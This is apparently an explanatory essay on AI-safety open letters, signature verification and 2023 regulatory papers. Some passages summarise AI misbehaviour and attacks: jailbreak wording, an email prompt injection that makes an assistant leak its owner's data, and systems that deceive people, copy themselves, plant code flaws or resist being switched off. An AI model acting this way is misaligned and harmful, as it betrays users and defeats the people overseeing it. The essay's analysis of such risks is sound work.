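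The staff statement of July 2026 posed a harder problem, because a signature on it matters only if the signer works at a frontier AI company, and some people who do may fear their employer's reaction. The organisers therefore accepted anonymous signatures. A plain-text copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267, nearly a quarter, did not. The named signatories are fairly easy to check, because many gave a job title and their colleagues would notice an impostor. For the anonymous ones, readers have to trust that the organisers confirmed where each person works. Accepting anonymous signatures may still be reasonable, since it includes people who would otherwise stay silent, but anyone quoting the total should mention that part of it depends on this trust.

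In October 2026 a group of scientists asked AI developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) lists 420 people alphabetically, with a title, institution and country for almost every one, so readers can quickly look them up on university websites. The public list also exposes small mistakes, such as an entry that seems to repeat the signatory's first name in place of the surname, apparently a slip in filling out a form. The reported totals varied for this letter too. On 13 October, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) gave a rounded figure and noted that LeCun had not signed, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories, perhaps because more people had signed by then.

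Organisers can also show readers which names they have checked. The website of the Leiden Declaration, another text that collected signatures in 2026, emails each person a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes. People who use an institutional address can have a badge beside their name showing that the site has verified the email. Clicking the link proves only that a person controls a mailbox. A university or company address also ties that mailbox to an employer, whereas anyone can open a free account in someone else's name.

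The best way to check signatures depends on the size of the list. Organisers can check 400 professors by hand, but with 100,000 members of the public they have to rely on software. This only confirms that the email addresses work, and readers couldn't identify most of the people behind them anyway.

### False and doubtful authors

Papers are less exposed to pranks than open letters because the public can't add names to them through a form. ArXiv requires every co-author's consent but relies largely on the submitter's honesty, and outsiders have sometimes broken the rule. Many journals also check by emailing every listed author when a manuscript arrives.

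A falsely listed author is unlikely to go unnoticed for long on a short list, because the other authors know whom they worked with. Researchers also get automatic alerts about papers that appear under their names, and colleagues ask them about the work. On a paper with 20 authors, one of them would probably object within days. A false listing among several hundred names is harder to catch, since few people on the list know all the others.

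The more common problem is the honorary author, a real person who agreed to be listed but did too little to deserve it. In a 2011 BMJ survey of corresponding authors at six leading medical journals, Joseph Wislar and colleagues found that about 18% of articles had at least one honorary author. The rate may be higher or lower for AI policy papers, but there is an obvious temptation to list famous people, because their names get a paper read. Readers can't tell from a list of names whether a well-known professor wrote a chapter or skimmed a draft. Some papers make this clearer by listing authors in order of contribution or stating who did what.

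An undisclosed interest can do more damage than a false name. In 1998 the Lancet published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues that suggested a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. All thirteen names were genuine, but Wakefield had not disclosed that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers was paying him. Ten of the thirteen retracted the paper's interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010.

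People who write AI policy papers may hold shares in companies that their recommendations would affect, or receive grants from donors with strong views about AI. Their affiliations reveal only some of this, and open letters usually disclose even less. The pause letter did not mention that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which readers learned from the press.

### Two earlier petitions

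The Oregon petition had the same problem in 1998. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private body, asked American scientists to sign a text that urged their government to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. Pranksters added the names of a Spice Girls member and fictional television doctors to the list. The organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatories.

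Scientific American took a random sample of 30 people from about 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of those was an active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign, three didn't remember the petition, one had died and five never answered. Nobody appears to have done the same for the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec came closest, but their sample was not random. Contacting a random sample would be an easy way to find out how many names on any large list belong to qualified people who still agree with what they signed.

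In October 2020 academics from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford launched the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued that governments should protect people vulnerable to COVID-19 and let everyone else live normally. Sky News soon found "Dr Johnny Bananas" and "Dr Person Fakename" among the signatories, and homeopaths among the supposed experts. Opponents emphasised the false names, but the main dispute was about whether the strategy would kill people. The academics still gained political influence. They met the US health secretary within days of the launch, and in 2025 one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health.

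### How much the false names hurt the pause letter

The false names did some harm. Gorrell wrote that several people who worked in AI had privately told him they were "shocked" by some of the names and didn't trust the list because it was "basically impossible to vet". FLI most wanted signatures from these people's colleagues. The false signatures were also in the headline of the Asia Business Daily story, so for some readers in South Korea they were the main news about the letter.

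But the letter's most serious critics, such as Timnit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan, would have made the same criticisms if every signature had been genuine. Even Vice, which mentioned the impostors in its second paragraph, spent most of its article on the substance. UNESCO still responded to the letter that same week.

Scientists and executives did not become wary of joint appeals either. Mostaque signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, as did Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had complained about how the pause letter cited her. Aguirre and Tegmark signed too, so the organisers evidently didn't think FLI's leaders would discredit the list. The May statement is weaker evidence about FLI's own reputation, because a different organisation ran it and checked the names. FLI's 2025 statement is a better test, and it collected more than twice as many signatures as the pause letter on either of its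 published totals.

The false names probably brought the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a few days of bad publicity and lost it the trust of some people in the industry, but there is no sign that they affected whether a pause happened. In a review one year later, FLI blamed the lack of a pause on the developers' commitment to "speed and their own competitive advantage". FLI had an interest in blaming the developers rather than its own web form, but its explanation fits the events better. A pause needed the agreement of the people who ran the leading laboratories, and the only one of them listed at the launch was Altman, whose signature was fake.

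## The one-sentence statement on extinction risk

Sam Altman did sign the next major appeal, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence of 22 words, in which the signatories ask the world to treat mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. These were the three people whose agreement a pause would have needed most, but the center did not ask them for a pause or any other specific action.

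### What the 22 words commit a signatory to

Signing the statement does not commit anyone to a particular way of reducing the risk, or to the view that anyone should stop building stronger models. A government that limits computing power could say it was mitigating the risk of extinction, and so could a company that builds ever stronger models because it thinks its rivals would build them less carefully.

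The word "extinction" commits signatories to the view that AI could kill everyone, which excludes people who expect nothing worse than mass unemployment. But the statement gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign, since even that chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, and so can someone who puts it at nine in ten. People who expect dangerous systems in five years can sign the same statement as people who expect them in eighty.

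The phrase "from AI" does not specify how AI might cause extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised a discussion of Yoshua Bengio's ideas about how AI systems might come to act against humanity, which the center had published shortly before the launch. A malicious person could order a system to do harm, its designers could specify its goal badly, it could take harmful steps towards a harmless goal, or competition could favour systems that behave selfishly. A signatory need not believe in all of these. For example, a biologist who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus can sign without thinking that a machine will ever pursue its own goals.

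The most demanding word is probably "global", because it implies that no company or country can deal with the problem alone. "Priority" is weaker, because it could mean a research budget, an annual conference or a treaty with inspectors, and "a" rather than "the" leaves room for other priorities.

"Alongside" has two readings. On the stronger one, the risk of extinction from AI deserves about as much effort as nuclear war. The center's press release encouraged this reading with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and The Decoder reported the statement as a call to take extreme AI risks as seriously as nuclear war. On the weaker reading, AI is one more danger that governments should work on. The weaker reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, since things can stand alongside each other without being equal. Even the stronger reading requires less than it seems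 to, because most governments were badly prepared for COVID-19, and one that neglected AI just as much would be treating the two risks alike.

The statement does not mention climate change. Including it might have reduced support among American conservatives, and some climate campaigners might have disliked the comparison with AI risk. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners, still signed the statement.

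### Why the drafters stopped at one sentence

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, who thought a single sentence would win broader agreement than a letter. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. A month before the statement's launch, *Facing AI Extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described how the White House press secretary had laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone.

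In a preamble to the statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to make this easier and to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The pause letter was badly suited to this because people signed it for different reasons. Some feared extinction, some wanted to curb a few powerful companies, and some were angry about low-paid data workers, so a researcher who saw a colleague's name on it could not tell which of these concerns the colleague shared. Readers can infer much more about a person's beliefs from a signature on the 22-word statement.

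Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a further reason in an interview with the New York Times. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought that pushing for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. He told an Australian broadcaster that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

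The pause letter had made a specific request, and its critics had argued about which systems it covered, who would check compliance, and whether other countries would catch up. These objections did not apply to the center's sentence, which made no specific request.

Moshe Vardi had signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with nearly all of it. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which had only one sentence to agree or disagree with.

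### Who signed and who did not

Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed by the launch. The center had first shown the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the main AI companies, where some employees signed. Many of those employees may therefore have known that Hinton supported the statement when they decided to sign.

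The list began with Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The center's press release also named Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Martin Hellman, a founder of modern cryptography. Specialists in pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change signed too, as did a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes. According to the center's newsletter, the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil.

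AI companies were far better represented than on the pause letter, which nobody from OpenAI had signed at first. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed the statement, as did several co-founders of Anthropic.

By October 2024 the list had grown to about 690 names. Those who signed after the first day included Bill Gates, US Representative Ted Lieu, and two co-founders of xAI, the company Elon Musk announced in July 2023. The total was still only a small fraction of the pause letter's, partly because the center was selective about whom it listed.

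The list is a poor guide to what its signatories think today. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still described Murati as OpenAI's chief technology officer and Mustafa Suleyman as the head of Inflection AI, although both had left those jobs in 2024. The page gives no signing dates and doesn't show whether signatories still agree with the sentence.

Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was the most conspicuous non-signatory. The center noted in its press release that no leader from his employer, Meta, had signed, though two less senior Meta employees later appeared on the list. CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face had signed either. Several researchers who had attacked the pause letter, including Timnit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan, also did not sign.

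Some of the people missing from the list were not sceptics. Musk, who signed the pause letter, was not on it in October 2024, although he has put the chance of extinction as high as 20%. Perhaps nobody asked him, or he didn't want to appear beside Altman.

Eliezer Yudkowsky signed the statement, although he had refused to sign the pause letter because he wanted an indefinite moratorium. Altman, who ran the company that such a moratorium would have hurt most, also signed. Because they both signed, the statement is stronger evidence that people take the risk seriously, but it is almost useless to a minister who has to choose between their policies.

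### Objections and replies

Many people suspected that the company heads were using the statement as advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated an argument by its columnist Brian Merchant that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI suited Altman's marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The newspaper also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz thought the campaign might be linked to company heads' calls for regulation. Social media companies had previously asked for rules and then gained a say in writing them.

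Altman's conduct that month gave the critics some support. He told the US Senate that AI needed government intervention and favoured licences for companies that build the most advanced models. Large firms can get such licences more easily than small ones. But DW reported that he also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly took the threat back. He seems to have supported regulation in general more than its details, which the one-sentence statement did not cover.

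This objection does not explain why the others signed. Most of the signatories were academics, and a professor of infectious diseases, for example, earns nothing from a higher valuation of OpenAI. Some professors may have signed to look responsible without changing their own research, but that is a different motive from selling chatbots.

Kantrowitz also complained that the center's funding was opaque, and the center did not immediately answer the Los Angeles Times' question about it. One of the center's main funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who signed the statement. Moskovitz had long worried about AI risk but had also invested in Anthropic. The center should have explained this on the statement's page.

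The more serious problem with the company heads' support was that they already had remedies to offer. A week before the launch, Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Readers who accepted the warning and wanted to know what to do would easily have found OpenAI's answer. The statement itself contained no remedies, including the one favoured by signatories who wanted to shut OpenAI down.

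Other critics said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Researchers have since run experiments to look for this effect. Gebru objected that the people raising the alarm about AI's power had themselves invested billions of dollars in AI companies. Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to focus on known risks rather than speculative ones.

Hendrycks answered that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were important and urgent too. "Societies can manage multiple risks at once", he wrote. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety also supported proposals from the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's present harms. One was to make developers legally liable for damage their systems cause, whether through copyright infringement or a chemical weapon. Another was to ensure that people can override automated decisions.

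Hendrycks was right that such measures would help with both kinds of harm. His answer works less well for problems such as the pay of data workers, which no plausible measure against extinction would improve. Legislators also have limited time, so they cannot always act on every problem. The center mentioned other "important and urgent risks" in its preamble, but newspapers mostly quoted the 22-word statement, which mentions no AI risk except extinction.

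The hardest objection to answer is that the signatories had promised nothing. DW noted on the day the statement was published that it did not explain what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. It is hard to think of anything a company could do that would break it. Altman could sign in May and train a larger model in June without contradicting himself, since he could say that safety was still a priority alongside other things. At most, signatories would be inconsistent if they later dismissed the whole subject.

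Supporters can reply that the center was trying to start a discussion, and that governments won't negotiate a treaty about a danger they are embarrassed to mention. That is a good defence of the statement as a first step, and it means the company heads should be judged by what they did afterwards.

### What signatories said in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 several signatories were giving numerical estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who signed in 2023, now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as intended. In September 2026 he said that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was over 10%, and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He had just backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher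 who resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

Paul Christiano, another signatory, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week. He expected that if companies built superintelligence without better alignment methods, humanity would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die". He had run an independent research centre in 2023, but he was now giving this warning as a board member with a formal say in what OpenAI does.

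The company heads were less exact. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This is higher than Hubinger's figure, but it isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because it also covers severe job losses and dangerous misuse (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper quoted Altman as saying that navigating the risks "could go very wrong". Both phrases are vaguer than "extinction", the word the two men endorsed in 2023.

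None of these numbers is a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted the view that they reflect a "gut feeling", and noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The center's decision to leave out probabilities looks sensible, because the signatories would have been arguing about guesses.

The suspicion of marketing also came back. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. It would have been a strange way to market the company, because even investors who might be impressed by a dangerously powerful product are unlikely to be impressed that the company doesn't know how to control the product's successor.

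Some of the scientists now openly blamed the companies. Bengio argued that firms racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

Krueger moved furthest from the wording he had initiated. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments changed course. He no longer wanted to put extinction alongside other risks, and he changed the wording in the title of Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. Two months later he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments could enforce by controlling or eliminating the most advanced chips. He wished the world had listened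 in 2023 (Krueger, 2026, *Rogue AI is already here*).

In the same article, Krueger accused Anthropic of abandoning a commitment not to release systems that might cause catastrophic harm, and of justifying this by saying that others were racing ahead. He could point to a specific promise because Anthropic had written one in its safety policy. He could not have based a similar charge on the statement that Amodei signed, which contains no specific promise.

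### How much the wording mattered

The Center for AI Safety claimed at the end of 2023 that it had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023)). It had some evidence, since the British prime minister had responded to the statement and the president of the European Commission had quoted it in full. But the center was judging its own work, and nobody can say how much the statement did to make the subject more respectable, because GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google all made news in the same spring.

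The statement was easy to reuse because it was short enough to fit on a slide, unlike the pause letter. One signatory later wrote, in a comment on the LessWrong forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, that almost all of their talks to officials, charities and business leaders included a slide with the full sentence and some of the signatories' names.

The names suggest that a more specific request would have attracted fewer company heads. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, as The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. The wording may not be the only reason, since the organisers and the timing were also different. Still, it is hard to imagine the head of a company trying to build superintelligence signing a call to ban it, whoever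 organised it. If the center had asked for a ban in 2023, its signatories would probably have been mostly worried academics, and the statement would have received less front-page coverage.

The statement does not seem to have reached the general public to the same degree. When Hubinger's post spread in September 2026, Axios reported that millions of people were only then discovering that leading researchers routinely discussed the odds of extinction. Hundreds of those researchers had signed a public sentence about it more than three years earlier. The same warning had become more frightening because AI systems were now much more capable. But Hubinger also gave a probability, a ten-year period and an admission that his employer had no solution. The center had left all such details out of the statement so that more people would sign.

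## Two argued papers of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction proposed no remedies, but two groups of experts soon published some. In July 2023, 24 people from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies released a long white paper on how governments could regulate the most capable models. In October, a group of 24, nearly all of them academics, published a short paper on the dangers of AI systems that act on their own, which listed steps for companies and governments to take. Only Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, worked on both.

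### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The abilities they feared included guiding a non-expert through making a new biological weapon and deceiving people to escape their control. They thought that no model on the market in mid-2023 was that dangerous. They wrote "could" into the definition because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether the next model was dangerous.

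Many existing and proposed AI rules depend on where people use a system, for example in policing or in power stations. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules would not be enough for frontier models, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, but its skill at a particular task can jump. Models suddenly became able to unscramble words, for instance, or to answer questions in Farsi. They acknowledged that other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Still, nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and it can gain abilities after its release, when customers train it further on their own data, connect it to search engines and other tools, or find better ways to prompt it. Telling a language model to think step by step, for example, makes it better at solving problems.

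It is also hard to stop a released model from causing harm. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the training. An attacker can hide instructions in something the model reads, such as an email that tells an AI assistant to send out its owner's private data. Developers often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the same persuasive writing skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

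Finally, models spread quickly. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights, or trained parameters, to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that models made this way fell short of ChatGPT. Thieves can also copy a model before its developer releases it.

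These difficulties make each other worse. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and six months later a user finds that the model can help design a pathogen. The company can no longer withdraw the model, and a regulator who watches only hospitals and power stations would have had no reason to examine it. This is the paper's best argument for starting regulation while a model is still in training, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

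### Standards, information and licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regulatory system with three building blocks. Researchers, companies, ethicists and consumer representatives would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would get much more information about how companies develop frontier models. Governments would make sure companies followed the standards.

A co-author at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, listed gathering information first among the steps governments could take immediately. A regulator could ask for voluntary disclosure and then make reporting compulsory, as American law already does for the finances of publicly traded companies. It could also order audits and protect employees who report dangers. Spies and criminals would want this information, so the paper recommended that regulators collect only what they clearly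 need.

To enforce the standards, governments could start with voluntary certification, though "Frontier AI Regulation" argues that this would probably not be enough. A stricter option is an authority that can fine companies, publish the names of offenders or keep them out of the market. The strictest is to require a licence, either to release a frontier model widely, much as drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, or to develop one at all. The paper notes that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and makes people who keep certain dangerous germs register with the government.

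Critics focused on the licences, but the authors had proposed them cautiously. They thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest work, when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers too much. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where the lead author worked, used the phrase "may even include licensing requirements" in its summary, *Frontier AI Regulation*.

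The paper also suggests a first set of safety standards. A developer would

- assess each model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends;
- give outside experts enough access, time and money to test it properly;
- follow a fixed protocol that links the assessed risk to the conditions of release;
- keep watching after the release, and repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months.

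The protocol has four levels. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology would need no special restrictions. If tests found nothing severe but left a lot of doubt, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. An assistant that could help create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them might be released with strict safeguards, such as identity checks on users. A system that could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

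Such rules need a way to tell which models they cover, a problem the pause letter had left unsolved. "Frontier AI Regulation" described its own definition as too imprecise for a law, and its appendix discussed several options without recommending one. The simplest was to cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, which was probably more than anyone had used by then. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach it. Anyone who can afford so much computation can probably afford to comply. The paper also noted that the threshold would gradually let through stronger models as training methods improve, and that someone could take a published model just below it and train it further.

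### What the names vouch for

The paper's first page has a disclaimer that "inclusion as an author does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper", and inclusion doesn't commit anyone's employer either. People could qualify as authors by writing, editing or doing research, but also by giving detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft. That standard is looser than the medical journals' rule on authorship.

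Because of the disclaimer, the author list doesn't show whether a particular author supports a particular proposal. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft, may have favoured licences or thought them a mistake. But someone who believed that companies could regulate themselves would probably not have signed an abstract saying that government intervention will be needed. The 24 names are therefore fairly good evidence of support for the abstract, but weak evidence of support for any detail later in the paper. The evidence is stronger for the six lead authors, whom the paper credits with setting its direction.

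"Frontier AI Regulation" also records some of its authors' disagreements, which open letters almost never do. Some of them wanted to define frontier AI as any attempt to push general abilities beyond what exists, because a regulator could then apply the definition without first estimating how dangerous a model might be. They also noted that their list of open questions included points on which they disagreed. Readers can learn more about a group's divisions from this than from the 31,810 names under the pause letter.

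Other documents separate responsibility from agreement more clearly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has a disclaimer saying that it does not represent the views of any individual contributor, any supporting government or even the chair. The chair still has ultimate responsibility for the text, so readers know whom to ask about a mistake, even though they cannot count the contributors as endorsers.

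### Company staff among the authors

Eight of the July paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm. Four were at or linked to OpenAI, two worked at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI. A ninth had done the work while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were among them, so people from the companies that would need licences helped to decide what the paper proposed. Later readers could easily miss this. For example, *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a comparison of governance proposals by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the paper as its case study for "Academia" and OpenAI's own plans to represent industry.

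The objection is that licences protect established companies. A large firm can hire lawyers and testers to satisfy a regulator, and a small rival or a volunteer project often can't. Jeremy Howard, a researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published the best-known version of this argument the same month. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, because they would concentrate power in an unsustainable way. Howard feared that this could undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment, and he wanted openness and wide consultation. He had also given feedback on the ideas in the July paper before it was published, and its acknowledgements thank him.

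"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators are competent, and argued that policymakers should design rules to counter this. It suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop companies abusing market dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems. To limit regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, it suggested waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before anyone put the proposals into practice. It also raised the concern that governments could abuse the power to decide who may build AI.

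These are sensible remedies, but they get only a phrase or a footnote each in the paper, while the licences get more than a page. On regulatory capture, the authors warn that rules informed by private-sector experts may favour the industry, without mentioning how many such experts had worked on their own proposal. Their better defence is the threshold in the appendix, because a rule that starts at 10^26 operations applies to the richest developers and not to small ones, at least until a regulator lowers the threshold. The authors also warn of "regulatory creep", in which regulators gradually widen the list of abilities they treat as dangerous and overburden developers.

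Later research supports the general worry about industry influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, concluded that the industry had gained extensive influence over American debates on regulating general-purpose AI, and that capture could hinder goals such as safety and fairness. But Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found that people most often justified capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. The July paper doesn't fit this pattern because it argues for regulation, though a company that expects rules may still prefer to help write them.

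By 2026 the heads of the leading companies were openly asking for such rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that, within five weeks, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive praised Hassabis's plan. This agreement could mean that incumbents expect to gain from licensing, as critics suspected in 2023, or that the dangers have become harder to deny.

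### From rapid progress to loss of control

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, appeared in October, a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit, where governments met to discuss the most capable models. It has much less on regulation and more on why regulation is urgent. Its argument has several steps, and a reader can reject one without rejecting those before it.

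"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" began with the speed of AI development. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software. Companies were racing to build general systems that match people at most mental work, and they had enough cash to make the largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. AI was also starting to speed up AI research by helping to write programs and collect data. According to the paper, there was no fundamental reason why progress should stop at the human level, so people should take seriously the possibility of AI outperforming humans in many critical areas "within this decade or the next".

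"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" then turned to autonomy. An AI that only answers questions has few ways to do damage, but companies were building systems that plan, act and pursue goals. People had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. Such a system might pursue a bad goal because a criminal gave it one, or because a well-meaning developer failed to specify the right one. Nobody knows how to reliably make an AI's behaviour match complicated human values, and a developer in a race may skip expensive tests.

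"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" next argued that people might be unable to stop an advanced system with a bad goal, which is the step sceptics doubt most. The system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and insert security flaws into the code it writes to exploit later. All of this follows if the system is skilled enough and has a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2023, the evidence for such a reason came mostly from theory and small experiments.

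The paper also described a way of losing control that requires no scheming. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that keep paying people to check its decisions may lose to rivals who don't. They might hand over important roles one by one until nobody can take them back. This version is easier to believe because it relies only on ordinary competition. According to the paper, either path could end in large-scale loss of life and even human extinction.

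"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also tried to prevent the quarrel over present and future harms that had followed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. It said that misinformation and discrimination were already evident, that dealing with present and future harms was "not a question of either/or", and that the same research and institutions would often help with both.

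### A third of the budget, and other recommendations

The best-known recommendation in the October paper is that major tech companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would go to problems that will not be solved just by making AI more capable: supervising systems that are good at producing false but convincing answers, making AI behave predictably in new situations, understanding how it works inside, and detecting dangerous abilities earlier.

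The authors did not explain why they chose a third. They described the share as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, but a company that spent exactly a third on safety and ethical use could still spend twice as much on capabilities. They also did not define "safety and ethical use", so a company could count work on a spam filter. Hadfield later called a third "the minimum", according to the University of Oxford's press release for the journal version, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

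The recommendations for governments overlap heavily with those in the July paper, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Regulators should require companies to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They should monitor the use of supercomputers and test advanced systems before release. Developers should be liable for harm from frontier models that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Governments should also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, pause it if worrying abilities appear, and demand security that can withstand hackers working for a state. Bengio and colleagues wanted to spare small, predictable models and academic research from undue bureaucracy.

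Until laws existed, companies were to publish "if-then commitments", naming dangerous abilities in advance and promising specific safety measures if their models turned out to have them. Outsiders would check the details. This avoided the dispute over timelines, because a company that expects no danger for decades loses nothing by promising to act when it comes.

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues on 20 May 2024, the day before a second AI summit opened in Seoul. It had a 25th author, the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell, and a title that now included the word "extreme". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* asked governments to be ready to halt both the development and the deployment of worrying systems, where the October version had "pause development", and to limit how much autonomy AI gets in key social roles. It also called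 for requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do. According to a forum post with long extracts, *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the paper also demanded that auditors get full access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. It kept the one-third share from the earlier version. The changes put more of the burden on developers and made the recommendations easier to turn into law.

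### What an official could do with each request

The pause letter and the two papers all responded to the fear that companies were moving too fast, but a ministry official could use them in very different ways.

| Source | Request | Addressed to | Possible next step for an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs, then governments | Call the labs to a meeting, or start drafting an emergency law |
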